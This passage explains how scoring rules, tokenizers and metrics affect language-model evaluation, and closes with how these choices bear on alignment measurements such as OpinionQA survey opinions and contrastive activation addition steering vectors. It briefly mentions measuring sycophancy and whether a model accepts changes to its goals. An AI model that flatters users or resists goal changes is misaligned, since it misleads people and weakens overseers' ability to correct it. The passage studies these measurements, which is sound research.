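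They also describe a case in which the error clearly comes from the wording of the correct option rather than from the model's knowledge. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the evaluator writes the correct option as "U.S. of A.", it gives "Canada" the higher probability.

In principle, the solution is to add up the probabilities of all wordings that mean the same thing, as the marginal probability does for all tokenizations of one text. But nobody can list every wording of an answer, so Holtzman and colleagues use PMI normalization instead. PMI compares an answer's score with a baseline, which is low for "whirlpool bath" because the phrase is rare after any prompt.

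The choice of neutral prompt matters for PMI. Holtzman and colleagues found that estimates of an answer's probability without any context "vary wildly", so they use the end of the question's own template as the neutral prompt. For "The bar closed because", this is just "because". OpenAI's researchers had used the more general "Answer:" or "A:" for GPT-3. This improved results on only 5 of 17 datasets, according to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023).

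### When PMI helps

PMI was the most accurate of the three rules on six of Holtzman and colleagues' nine free-text datasets with the largest GPT-3 model. Its largest gain over the raw sum was 25 points, on OpenBookQA. Length can't explain all of the improvement, because PMI also did better on RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, where all labels have the same number of tokens. The raw sum and the per-token score therefore both gave 56.0% on RTE, while PMI gave 64.3%.

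They also tested surface-form competition by reversing COPA, scoring the same premise after each possible cause instead of scoring the two causes after "The bar closed because". This makes the scored text identical for both options, removing any difference in length or wording. All the scoring rules performed well in this setting, which suggests that the options' wording had caused many of the original errors.

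PMI probably did badly on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy because it subtracts each answer's general probability, which is a useful clue on both datasets. The "No question" column shows that choosing the most probable answer without the question is right much more often than chance on these two datasets. On OpenBookQA, this method is right only 10.6% of the time, which is below chance, so subtracting the general probability helps.

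*What the HellaSwag?* (2025) found that more than 65% of models' predictions on HellaSwag stayed the same when the question was removed or replaced with "Lorem ipsum". A high HellaSwag score therefore partly reflects how well a model recognizes natural-sounding endings. PMI scores lower, but its score may be closer to what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, pursue the same goal with a score that isolates how much the question shifts an answer's probability. They report that this score stayed stable when they modified the answer options, whereas the raw and length-normalized scores were vulnerable to superficial features of the options.

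PMI also has a bias. It selects the answer that makes the question most probable, and as Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, questions then compete for probability as wordings did before. An answer such as "water" fits many questions, so it makes each one less probable and gets a lower PMI score. There is no general proof that PMI picks the same answer as adding up the probabilities of all the wordings would.

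### More probability on the listed answers

Wiegreffe and colleagues found a way to tell when surface-form competition cannot have changed a model's choice. Add up the probabilities of all the listed answers. Whatever is left over is the most that other wordings could have taken. If the leftover is smaller than the gap between the top two answers, even giving all of it to the second answer wouldn't change the winner:

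1 − Σ P(aᵢ | q) < P(first) − P(second)

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the leftover probability of 0.10 is smaller than the 0.20 gap between them, so the choice is safe.

They applied this test to six models from 2023 or earlier, on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, with up to eight worked examples in the prompt. When the prompt contained only the question, as in ordinary answer-text scoring, hardly any choices were safe. For the base model OPT 30B on MMLU, 0.2% of choices were safe without examples and 2.2% with eight. When the prompt also listed the options and the model still had to give the answer's text, the share of safe choices reached 49% with eight examples. With lettered options it reached 89%. A choice that fails the test isn't necessarily wrong, because the leftover probability may be on texts unrelated to any of the answers.

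Listing the options also made some models less accurate, when it should have made them more accurate if surface-form competition were the main cause of errors. The table shows the rank correlation between accuracy and the total probability on the listed answers, across prompt formats and numbers of examples.

| Model | Type | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 curie | Base | −0.84 | −0.88 | −0.50 |
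| GPT-3 davinci | Base | 0.45 | −0.62 | 0.78 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | Instruction-tuned | 0.47 | −0.63 | 0.84 |
| text-davinci-003 | Further trained | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | Instruction-tuned | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Curie and OPT 30B were most accurate when the listed answers had the least probability. FLAN-T5's perfect correlations are partly due to its training data, which included CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA.

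These results show that the total probability on the options is a poor proxy for accuracy. They are weaker evidence about the harm from surface-form competition, because listing the options also changes the task. A weak base model may be unable to use a list or match an answer to its letter, which can lower accuracy more than knowing the exact wording raises it. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran an experiment that supports this interpretation, in which they removed parts of the MMLU prompt. Showing the options without the question raised the total probability on them from about 0% to 67% on average, but raised accuracy by only 6 points. Adding the question then raised accuracy by 12 points and the total probability by only 3 points.

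Wiegreffe and colleagues found that PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt left out the answer options, but they tested only three datasets, which did not include HellaSwag or ARC-Easy. When the prompt included the options, PMI generally made the two strongest models, text-davinci-003 and FLAN-T5, less accurate. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend PMI without listed options for base models, and lettered options without any normalization for instruction-tuned models.

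### When the options are in the prompt

A model given the options in its prompt may prefer long ones for reasons unrelated to summing log-probabilities. Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) studied this in vision-language models, which take images as well as text, in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*. The models had to choose, for example, the description that fits a photograph of a bird or a dog. GPT-4o rewrote the options so that the correct one was shorter or longer than the three wrong ones.

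All the models tested were biased toward long options. The researchers then applied PMI and length normalization to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For PMI, they subtracted each option's log-probability without the image from its log-probability with the image.

| Test | Method | Accuracy, correct answer shorter | Accuracy, correct answer longer | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, species not named | None | 26.6% | 93.4% | – |
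| | PMI | 46.5% | 74.5% | +0.5 |
| | Length normalization | 41.9% | 85.8% | +3.9 |
| Dogs, breed named | None | 58.8% | 93.3% | – |
| | PMI | 69.7% | 78.5% | −2.0 |
| | Length normalization | 67.0% | 86.7% | +0.8 |

Both methods move the model's choices towards short options, which raises accuracy when the correct answer is short and lowers it when the correct answer is long. With PMI, the gains and losses nearly cancel. Atabuzzaman and colleagues also tried reading the model's preference from its early layers, where the bias is weaker. In the bird test, a version that treated all questions alike raised accuracy to 45.5% when the correct answer was short but cut it to 24.7% when the correct answer was long. Another version improved accuracy in both cases, but only because they specified in advance whether the correct answer was short or long.

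The length normalization results are hard to interpret. The published formula divides a negative log-probability by the option's length, which should favor long options, but the choices moved towards short ones. This could happen if the code divides positive numbers, such as logits. The PMI results don't have this problem.

The long descriptions also contain more details to check against the picture, but this probably explains only a small part of the effect. On the bird test, GPT-4o scored 71.2% when all options were long and 62.8% when all were short. The gap was much larger when the lengths were mixed, with 92.8% when only the correct answer was long and 45.2% when only the correct answer was short.

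Text-only models can be just as sensitive to option length. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) reports that the MMLU score of Qwen 2.5 1.5B dropped from 89 to 36 when the options changed in length but the questions stayed the same. Changing the scoring rule can't fully fix this, because part of the bias comes from how the model processes the options.

### Taking length out of the comparison

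Some researchers avoid choosing a scoring rule by using candidates with equal token counts. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) studied whether models can detect that their weights have been compressed to 8 or 4 bits. They gave all candidate answers, such as "16-bit", the same format and number of tokens, then scored each complete answer by the raw sum of its token log-probabilities. Researchers who copy this design have to check the token counts with each model's tokenizer. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, "16-bit" has one more token than "8-bit" unless the researcher pads the shorter label.

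*Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), which studies whether vision-language models really recheck their answers, compares a model's preference for its current answer with its preference for an earlier one. It scores both as letters or both as answer texts, which avoids the worst mismatch, a letter against a long text. Answer texts can still differ in length, so it uses the average log-probability per token to normalize for length.

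Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, used the raw sum of log-probabilities and compared only sentences of eight words. They asked 100 English speakers which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter, and checked whether nine language models gave that sentence the higher probability. On random pairs, the models did not differ significantly in how well they matched people's choices, because they mostly agreed with each other. The researchers then searched for pairs on which two models disagreed, and on these GPT-2 matched people's choices best.

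Two eight-word sentences can still differ in token count, so a raw sum of log-probabilities might penalize a sentence for containing a rare name. Such a penalty can't explain at least one of GPT-2's errors. GPT-2 scored "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" at −32.3 and "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" at −50.7, while all ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust. A tokenizer is more likely to split "Vernon Roche" than the common words in the sentence about rust.

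Linguists who compare sentences of unequal length usually correct for both length and word frequency. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025) describe an influential proposal that a model's sentence probabilities largely reflect acceptability, but that length and word frequency affect these probabilities much more than they affect people's judgments. The best correction in that earlier work, the syntactic log-odds ratio, takes the model's log-probability for a sentence, subtracts the log-probability expected from word frequencies alone, and divides the result by the sentence's length. It combines a subtraction like PMI's with length normalization.

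Some benchmarks need no correction for length because of how their answers are written. In *Evalita-LLM* (Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues, 2025), a set of ten Italian tasks, the data for one task label each pair of sentences "SI" or "NO". Both labels have two letters, so if these are the scored answers, dividing each log-probability by the number of characters cannot change their ranking.

### Matching the rule to the answers

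If all answers have the same number of tokens, the raw sum and the per-token score rank them identically, and the raw sum is the simpler choice. PMI may still be worth using if some answers have unusual wording.

If answer lengths vary, an evaluator should first check whether the benchmark rewards a preference for length by counting how often the longest answer is correct and how often each scoring rule selects it. If the longest of four answers is correct 25% of the time and the per-token score selects it 40% of the time, that score over-corrects for length. The most promising option is then a correction with a fitted slope, in the style of Bayesian accuracy, provided that negative log-probability rises roughly linearly with length. A simpler precaution is to publish both scores, as *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) does for ARC-Easy because its answers differ in length.

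The evidence for PMI is strongest for base models when the prompt doesn't list the options and the "No question" choice does no better than guessing. If that choice does much better than guessing, PMI will probably lower accuracy, and the evaluator has to decide whether the test should reward clues in the answer texts alone. For long continuations like those in HellaSwag, length normalization gives much higher accuracy than the raw sum, but some of the correct choices it produces don't depend on the question.

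No scoring rule is known to be right when correct answers are systematically longer or shorter than wrong ones. A correction that ignores this pattern discards information, while one that uses it rewards the model for a habit of the test writers. Rewriting the options to similar lengths is safer than any formula. There is also no rule known to be right for questions without a correct answer, such as whether a model prefers a short refusal to a long explanation, because accuracy can't show which rule is better. *JET* (2026) notes that summed scores depend on the answers' wording and token length and on which candidates the researcher includes. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02, their shares of the total are 75% and 25%, but adding a paraphrase of the second with a probability of 0.04 cuts the first one's share to 50%.

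## Models trained to differ only in their tokenizer

A gap between two released models can't be attributed to their tokenizers. Qwen 3 and Llama 3 split text differently, but they also differ in training data, length of training and architecture (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., *TokSuite*, 2026). Pooling many released models doesn't help much, because larger models tend to have both lower bits per byte and higher task scores, whatever their tokenizers. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, researchers have to train models that differ only in their tokenizer.

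Models trained to differ only in their tokenizer can't be matched in every other respect. Suppose one tokenizer averages 4 bytes per token and another 5. If both models train on 100 billion tokens, the first trains on 400 gigabytes of text and the second on 500. If both train on the same 400 gigabytes, the second gets only 80 billion tokens and a fifth fewer updates. A larger vocabulary also adds parameters, because it needs a larger table of token vectors.

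Which model scores better can depend on what the researcher holds fixed. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared models that read single bytes with models that read ordinary tokens. The byte models had lower bits per byte at equal parameter counts, but the token models did at equal training compute. The byte models' training recipe also had two additions that the token models' recipe lacked, so the tokenizer wasn't the only difference.

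### Fourteen tokenizers, one training recipe

Altıntaş and colleagues took fourteen existing tokenizers, including those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, and trained a model of about a billion parameters (not counting token vectors) with each. The vocabularies range from 259 entries, for the byte-level ByT5, to over 256,000. All the models had the same architecture, mix of training data and training settings. About 40% of the training tokens were English, and 15% each were Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. If two vocabularies shared a token, both models started with the same random vector for it.

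The team trained each model on about 100 billion tokens, so the amount of text ranged from roughly 100 gigabytes for ByT5 to 471 for Gemma 2. As a check, they trained four models on equal amounts of text. The amount of text affected accuracy on ordinary questions but didn't account for the differences in robustness, the study's main subject.

To measure robustness, they wrote easy completion questions such as "The capital of France is" and had native speakers alter them the way real users might. The alterations include typos, missing accents, Turkish typed on an English keyboard and a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin "a". Counting small sets on arithmetic and science, the benchmark has about 5,000 items. The models answered by answer-text scoring with per-byte normalization, and the result for each kind of alteration is

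relative drop = (accuracy on unaltered questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on unaltered questions

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a relative drop of 0.25. The table shows six of the fourteen tokenizers. "Noise" covers typos, scanning errors and stray spaces. "Styled letters" are Unicode characters that look like decorated versions of ordinary letters.

| Tokenizer | Noise, English | Noise, other languages | Styled letters | Average over all alterations |
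|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| XGLM | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ByT5 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Tekken | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Mean of all fourteen | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

XGLM's result for styled letters comes from its tokenizer, which converts them to plain letters before splitting the text. For the same reason, the model can never write styled letters.

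TokenMonster's lead is more surprising, because its vocabulary has only 32,000 entries and comes entirely from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues speculate that it leads because it is more consistent: unlike most tokenizers, it uses the same token for "hello" with and without a leading space. Their experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the existing tokenizers they compare differ in algorithm, vocabulary size, training text and preprocessing all at once.

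The measure may also favor TokenMonster, whose model was less accurate on the unaltered questions. If guessing gives 25% accuracy, a model that falls from 90% to chance has a relative drop of 0.72, while one that falls from 70% to chance has a relative drop of only 0.64.

The team also trained models of three sizes with the Llama 3.2 tokenizer. The average drop was 0.26 at 300 million parameters, 0.26 at 1 billion and 0.22 at 7 billion. They conclude that the tokenizer matters more than size, which is a stronger claim than the results support. The drops for the thirteen tokenizers other than TokenMonster range from 0.22 to 0.27, so moving from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters helped almost as much as moving from the worst of these tokenizers to the best.

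### Eighty-five tokenizers on the same documents

*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) covers 44 tokenizers built for the experiment and two existing ones, nearly all with about 128,000 entries. Building most of the tokenizers makes it easier to tell which feature matters. The new ones vary in algorithm, training text, and the rules for cutting text into chunks before merging. Meister trained a new language model of 1.27 billion parameters with each.

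The public release that accompanies the study is larger. Schaeffer and Koyejo analyzed the part of it in which one 24-layer network read the same documents in the same order with 85 different tokenizers. Several things still varied:

- The vocabulary ranged from 64,000 to 200,000 entries, which moved the parameter count between 0.98 and 1.60 billion.
- The same documents came to between 9.0 and 10.5 billion tokens, so some models trained for more steps than others.
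- Each model could see 2,048 tokens at a time, which is a longer stretch of text for some tokenizers than for others.

These differences are much smaller than those between released models. They are also hard to separate from the tokenizer, since a tokenizer that produces fewer tokens always gives its model fewer steps on the same text.

Meister tested whether easily computed statistics of a tokenizer could remove the need to train a model with it. They partly could for bits per byte. Tokenizers that use their vocabulary more evenly had lower bits per byte on sentences in the training languages, with a rank correlation of −0.80. Accuracy was harder to predict. Of fourteen statistics, one significantly predicted scores on English grammar and one predicted scores on writing code. Meister traces both results to differences between groups of tokenizers, such as those built with different algorithms.

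Rankings of similar tokenizers are mostly noise. When Meister retrained the same configuration with different random seeds, bits per byte varied with a standard deviation of 0.0011. The twenty best tokenizers spanned 0.0069 bits per byte, and most neighbors in the ranking differed by less than one standard deviation. One training run per tokenizer can therefore rule out bad candidates but can't identify the best one.

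A tokenizer flaw also made some models in the study look better than they were. Three tokenizers built from English text alone lacked 32 of the 256 possible bytes and silently deleted them from any input. One of these bytes was the carriage return, an invisible line-ending character that appears in some of the test code but not in the code that the math-and-code models trained on. Models with these tokenizers never had to predict the deleted bytes, but those bytes still counted in the length that the total was divided by. With the deletions, one configuration scored 0.371 bits per byte on code, and it scored 0.399 after Meister retrained it with all 256 bytes. That difference is far larger than the seed noise in the main comparison. Evaluators can catch this flaw by decoding the tokens and checking that the result matches the original text.

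### Bits per byte and task scores

Schaeffer and Koyejo tested whether the tokenizers with the lowest bits per byte also had the highest task scores, as they should if lower bits per byte meant a better model. They used BLiMP (English grammar), GSM8K (grade-school math problems), and MBPP and HumanEval (short programs). They measured bits per byte on each benchmark's own problems and reference answers, so that the task scores and bits per byte covered the same text.

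A negative correlation means that lower bits per byte goes with higher scores. The third column gives the strongest correlation possible given the noise. If a score varies k times as much between tokenizers as between reruns of the same configuration, no correlation with it can exceed √(1 − 1/k²). For GSM8K, k is 1.4, which gives 0.70, and noise in the bits per byte lowers that to 0.66. The last column divides the measured correlation by this maximum, a standard way to estimate what the correlation would be without noise.

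| Benchmark | Measured correlation | Ceiling from noise | Estimate without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | +0.02 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| MBPP | −0.22 | 0.51 | −0.43 |
| HumanEval | −0.28 | 0.77 | −0.36 |
| GSM8K | −0.30 | 0.66 | −0.45 |

Schaeffer and Koyejo argue that noise weakens the correlations but doesn't explain why they are weak. BLiMP provides the strongest evidence for this, because its scores are the least noisy and its correlation is practically zero, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to +0.31. On the other three benchmarks, the correlations estimated with noise removed are moderate, and these estimates rest on only 15 configurations that Meister trained twice.

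The models could also barely do those three tasks. Meister reports that math and coding ability didn't emerge at this size with the general training mixture. Even after five of the models had trained on another 10 billion tokens, none solved more than 7% of the MBPP problems. When nearly every model fails nearly every problem, the scores can vary little with bits per byte or any other measure. The results show that bits per byte poorly predicts which of several small models will score higher, but they don't show that this is true of models that can do the tasks.

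The correlations also depend on the text used to measure bits per byte. On text held out from the training mixture, which Limisiewicz prefers, the rank correlation with GSM8K was −0.65, compared with −0.22 on the GSM8K problems. As an early warning for developers, bits per byte on the held-out text worked for only one task out of four, since the correlations with the other three were +0.11, −0.16 and −0.26. On multilingual text, lower bits per byte even correlated with lower BLiMP and MBPP scores.

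Schaeffer and Koyejo cite five other experiments with similar results. Each trained models with the same recipe but different tokenizers, and in all five, bits per byte separated the tokenizers more consistently than task scores did. In one, by Sander Land, twenty training seeds were enough to establish which family of tokenizers had lower bits per byte, but not which family did better on tasks.

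### Where the extra bits go

The surprisal of a correct answer, in bits, splits into three terms: format (how readily the model gives any of the listed answers), decision (how clearly it prefers the right one) and rendering. Accuracy depends only on the decision term. Schaeffer and Koyejo measured this split on 49 released models, 16 from *TokSuite* and 33 from *TokEval*. Each option was a single fixed string, so the rendering term was zero, and any difference between tokenizers had to come from the format or decision term.

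They summarized the result as a slope, the change in the decision term for each additional bit per byte. With a slope of 0.08, if one tokenizer gives 0.10 more bits per byte than another, about 0.008 of that difference is in the decision term and the remaining 0.092 is in the format. The table shows the slopes for answer-text scoring.

| Benchmark | *TokSuite*, 14 tokenizers | *TokEval*, 24 tokenizers |
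|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| HellaSwag | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.19 | 0.25 |

All eight slopes are below one half, so the format term accounts for most of the difference between tokenizers. The slopes for option letters are even lower, at most 0.18, but they are much weaker evidence because every model performed at chance on option letters, so the decision term could hardly vary with the tokenizer. On MMLU, the decision term made up about 80% of the correct letter's negative log-probability but almost none of the difference between tokenizers.

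HellaSwag is the exception, since its interval reaches above one half. People wrote its correct endings and an older language model wrote the wrong ones. A model that is good at predicting human text therefore gains more on the correct ending than on the wrong ones, which links bits per byte to which ending the model picks. Most of the link remained when Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the passage before the endings. The models picked the right ending 36% of the time with the passage and 31% without it, compared with 25% for guessing.

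Bits per byte still predicts accuracy to some extent. Across the 24 tokenizers from *TokEval*, the rank correlation between the bits per byte of the correct answer and accuracy was −0.81 on HellaSwag, −0.47 on MMLU and −0.37 on ARC-Easy. The decision term alone correlated more strongly with accuracy on HellaSwag (−0.94) and much more strongly on ARC-Easy (−0.89). An evaluator who has the log-probabilities of all the options can compute the decision term directly from them, so there is little reason to use bits per byte to predict accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

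### What one missing token does to a string

Comparing whole tokenizers can't show how leaving a particular string out of the vocabulary changes the probability a model gives it. For example, a model that has "hello" as one token might give the word less probability if it had learned it as "he" and "llo". Testing this directly would mean training another model for every string. Comparing strings inside the vocabulary with strings outside it doesn't isolate the effect either, because the ones inside are also more common.

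*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) uses regression discontinuity to estimate how including a string in the vocabulary changes the probability a model assigns to it. Economists use this method when a fixed threshold decides who gets a treatment. Byte-pair encoding adds tokens in order of frequency until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. The last string added and the first one left out have almost the same frequency, and the cutoff is chosen without regard to either. If probability would otherwise change smoothly with rank, a jump at the cutoff must therefore come from inclusion in the vocabulary.

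The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the merging procedure past the cutoff to find out which strings would have come next.
2. Take a window of about 5,000 strings around the cutoff and train the model with the ordinary vocabulary.
3. For each string, average the log-probability of its characters over all the places where it occurs in held-out text.
4. Fit a line with a jump at the cutoff:

   average log-probability = a + b × rank + ψ × (1 if the string is in the vocabulary, otherwise 0)

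The jump ψ is the estimated effect. For a model with 57 million parameters and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, and strings just outside it had −10.60. This difference of 2.88 nats means the same characters are roughly 17 times as probable when they form a single token. With WordPiece, another algorithm that builds its vocabulary step by step, the effect was 2.51 nats. The estimate was stable when the window had at least 1,000 strings on each side of the cutoff.

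A perfect model would show no effect, since it would give every string its true probability under any tokenizer. In an untrained model, a second token lowers a string's log-probability by another log 32,000, or 10.4 nats. The effect fell sharply early in training but slowly grew again after about 2,000 steps, although one might expect it to shrink steadily towards zero as a model learns.

The effect was smaller in larger models, but at 850 million parameters it was still around 1 nat, a factor of 2.7 in probability. It differed little between 340 and 850 million parameters, so it isn't clear that further growth would remove it. Lesci and colleagues trained only on English and tested no larger models, so the effect in models hundreds of times that size is unknown.

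They scored only the canonical tokenization, but that can hardly explain the result. To close a gap of 2.88 nats, other tokenizations would have to hold about 94% of an excluded string's probability, and estimates of their share for ordinary text are usually a few percent at most.

An effect of this size could change which answer wins in answer-text scoring. In the mold question, " breathing mask" scored 1.2 nats higher than " lead apron". A tokenizer that split " mask" in two might lower the right answer's score by 1 nat in a larger model and nearly 3 in a small one. This comparison is rough, because the estimates are averages over all contexts and the penalty may be smaller where the question strongly suggests the word. The penalty is in the model's own probabilities, so the evaluator can't avoid it by reading a different token, as they can with " B" and "B". PMI normalization might cancel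 part of it, since the same string is also penalized in the baseline, but Lesci and colleagues didn't test that.

### Comparing languages

When the same model is tested in several languages, its tokenizer splits some languages into far more tokens than others. Per-token perplexity can then make the language the model predicts worst look like the one it predicts best. Suppose a model's total loss is 60 nats on an English sentence of 15 tokens and 120 nats on the Russian translation, which has 60 tokens. The total loss is twice as high for Russian, but the average is 2 nats per token instead of 4, so the perplexity is about 7 for Russian and 55 for English.

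*Apples to Apples?* (2026) found this with BLOOM, a multilingual model trained on very little Russian. Russian had the best perplexity of the four languages. Chinese, the second-largest language in BLOOM's training data, came last on bits per byte and bits per character. Chinese text is short in both bytes and characters, so each unit carries more information, the reverse of the Burmese case.

The main experiment used 50 small GPT-2 models, each trained on only one language. There were ten languages with five vocabulary sizes each, and the training texts were translations of each other, so no language had richer material than another. If a metric measures how well a model has learned a language, the length of the test text in tokens, bytes or characters shouldn't determine the ranking. For most metrics, it nearly did:

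| Metric | Divides by | Measure of length | Rank correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Tokens | Tokens | −0.93 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | Tokens | Tokens | +0.89 |
| Bits per byte | Bytes | Bytes | −0.94 |
| Bits per character | Characters | Characters | −0.81 |
| Sentence total | Nothing | Tokens | −0.19 |

Mean reciprocal rank is based on the correct next token's rank in the model's ordering of the vocabulary, not its probability. It is the average of 1/rank, so a token ranked first scores 1 and a token ranked tenth scores 0.1. A smaller vocabulary has fewer tokens that could outrank the correct one, and the models with the smallest vocabularies scored best regardless of language.

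*Apples to Apples?* proposes leaving out the division. The evaluator adds up the negative log-probability of each whole sentence and compares the totals for sentences that are translations of each other, so each total covers the same meaning. In the example above, the totals of 60 and 120 nats correctly put English ahead. For BLOOM, ranking the four languages by sentence total gave the same order as ranking them by share of the training data.

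A translator's choice of words could also change the ranking. To test this, the study scored English news sentences and two independent German translations. English had a lower total than either translation, and a lower total than a set containing the better-scoring German version of each sentence. The ranking was unstable with up to 100 sentences and settled at about 500. The test covered only one pair of languages, and bits per byte was equally stable in it, although it ranked the two languages differently.

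The sentence total is the best of these metrics for comparing languages, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Its correlation with the number of characters was not significant, but the estimate was −0.38 across only ten languages, so a real relationship is possible. It also assumes that translations carry equal amounts of information, which Poelman and de Lhoneux question. Nor does it remove the advantage that a tokenizer can give a model before training. Within one language, every model scores the same text, so sentence totals rank models exactly as bits per byte does, and untrained models with different tokenizers still get different scores.

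Meister scored models on 215 languages, 184 of which were absent from training. Models whose tokenizers split text into more pieces had worse bits per byte on the languages seen in training, but better bits per byte over all 215. Meister attributes this to models making cautious predictions when a tokenizer with no suitable tokens falls back on single bytes, and confident mistakes when a tokenizer with broader coverage produces longer tokens. Low bits per byte on an unseen language may therefore show only that the model's predictions are suitably uncertain.

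Comparing accuracy avoids these problems with units, but it requires tests that are comparable across languages. According to *Apples to Apples?*, professionally translated tests of math or reading are the most comparable, while separate national exams differ in difficulty. Grammar tests are even harder to match. MultiBLiMP, a multilingual counterpart of BLiMP, has 7 items for Gujarati and 4,615 for Old Russian. A test of subject–verb agreement has no equivalent in Chinese, because Chinese verbs don't change to agree with their subjects.

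## Alignment findings under a different scoring rule

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, often relies on the same probabilities as exam benchmarks. Researchers use them to measure which opinions a model expresses, whether it prefers true statements and how readily it agrees with its users. Opinions and dispositions have no answer key, so the main way to check a finding is to score the same model differently and see whether the conclusion stays the same.

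### Whose opinions a model shares

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues turned Pew Research Center survey questions into a benchmark called OpinionQA. They read the probabilities of the option letters, rescaled them to add up to 1, and treated the result as the model's distribution of opinions. They then measured how far this distribution was from the answers of various groups of Americans. Base models were closest to people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Roman Catholics, and matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly. Models trained on human feedback appeared to move towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups.

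Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reused these surveys, which cover about 1,500 questions and 60 groups. They averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options to cancel label and order bias, and found that a model's similarity to a group depends mostly on how evenly the group's answers are divided.

Suppose 55% of group X and 90% of group Y answer yes to a yes-or-no question. A model that always picks "A" averages 50% yes over the two orders of the options. That is 5 points away from group X and 40 points away from group Y, so the model's answers seem to reflect the views of group X. They would seem just as close to those of any other group that is almost evenly split.

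The OpinionQA results fit this pattern. Lower-income people, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics gave the most evenly divided answers among the income, political and religious groups. People over 65 and widowed people gave the least evenly divided answers among the age and marital groups. The ranking of groups therefore reappears, but it reflects the people surveyed more than the models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same relationship in international surveys with about 2,300 questions and 60 national populations. On US census questions, the differences between models largely disappeared after averaging.

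A uniform average doesn't show that base models have balanced opinions either, because a model that chooses by position gets the same average as one that is undecided.

The cause of the shift after training on human feedback is less settled. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that label and order bias could have produced it. But instruction-tuned models are less uniform than base models, and before averaging, three of the largest (Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 models) didn't follow the general pattern. GPT-4's answers to the census questions were the closest to real people's, but they were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of 25 questions. These questions cover topics such as sex and health insurance, so the answers are weak evidence about opinions.

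Refusals are a separate problem. According to Wang and colleagues in *My Answer is C*, the OpinionQA team excluded "Refused" from the possible answers and reported that models rarely refuse. Wang and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it chose a listed "Refused" option or declined to answer. Llama 2 7B Chat refused about half the time, and the 70-billion-parameter version refused less than 10% of the time. Most of the six models refused most often under an instruction taken from OpinionQA, which only asks the model to select one of the options. They generally refused less when the instruction demanded a letter.

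Llama 2 came out after OpinionQA, so the earlier refusal rates may still be correct, but these results show that researchers can't assume a low rate for other models.

### Steering vectors and answer letters

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes for each token, in order to change its behaviour. A widely used way to make one is contrastive activation addition (CAA):

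1. Collect questions with two options, one of which shows the target behaviour, such as accepting a change to the model's goals.
2. Append each option's letter to the question in turn, and record the activations at the letter.
3. Subtract the activations for the other option from those for the target option, and average the differences over all the questions.
4. Multiply this average by a chosen strength and add it at the same layer while the model answers new questions.

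Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA on 40 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. They measured the logit difference between the target answer's token and the other answer's token at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line, whose slope they call steerability. With a slope of 2, raising the strength from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the logit difference, which multiplies the odds of the target answer over the other by about 7.4 (e²). A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the target answer. In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had a negative slope.

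The answer format accounted for much of this variation in some datasets. Steering worked better towards "A" in some datasets and towards "B" in others, and it usually worked better towards "Yes" than "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when they made the vectors. Subtracting a model's usual preference for a letter can't fix this, because that preference is the same before and after steering and so already cancels out when the change is calculated.

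Suppose a vector adds 1 to the logit of the target answer and 1.5 to the logit of "A". When "A" is the target, the logit difference rises by 2.5. When "B" is the target, it falls by 0.5. The average change of +1 looks like success even though half of the inputs move the wrong way. This can't be the whole explanation, since in other datasets the labels accounted for little of the variation.

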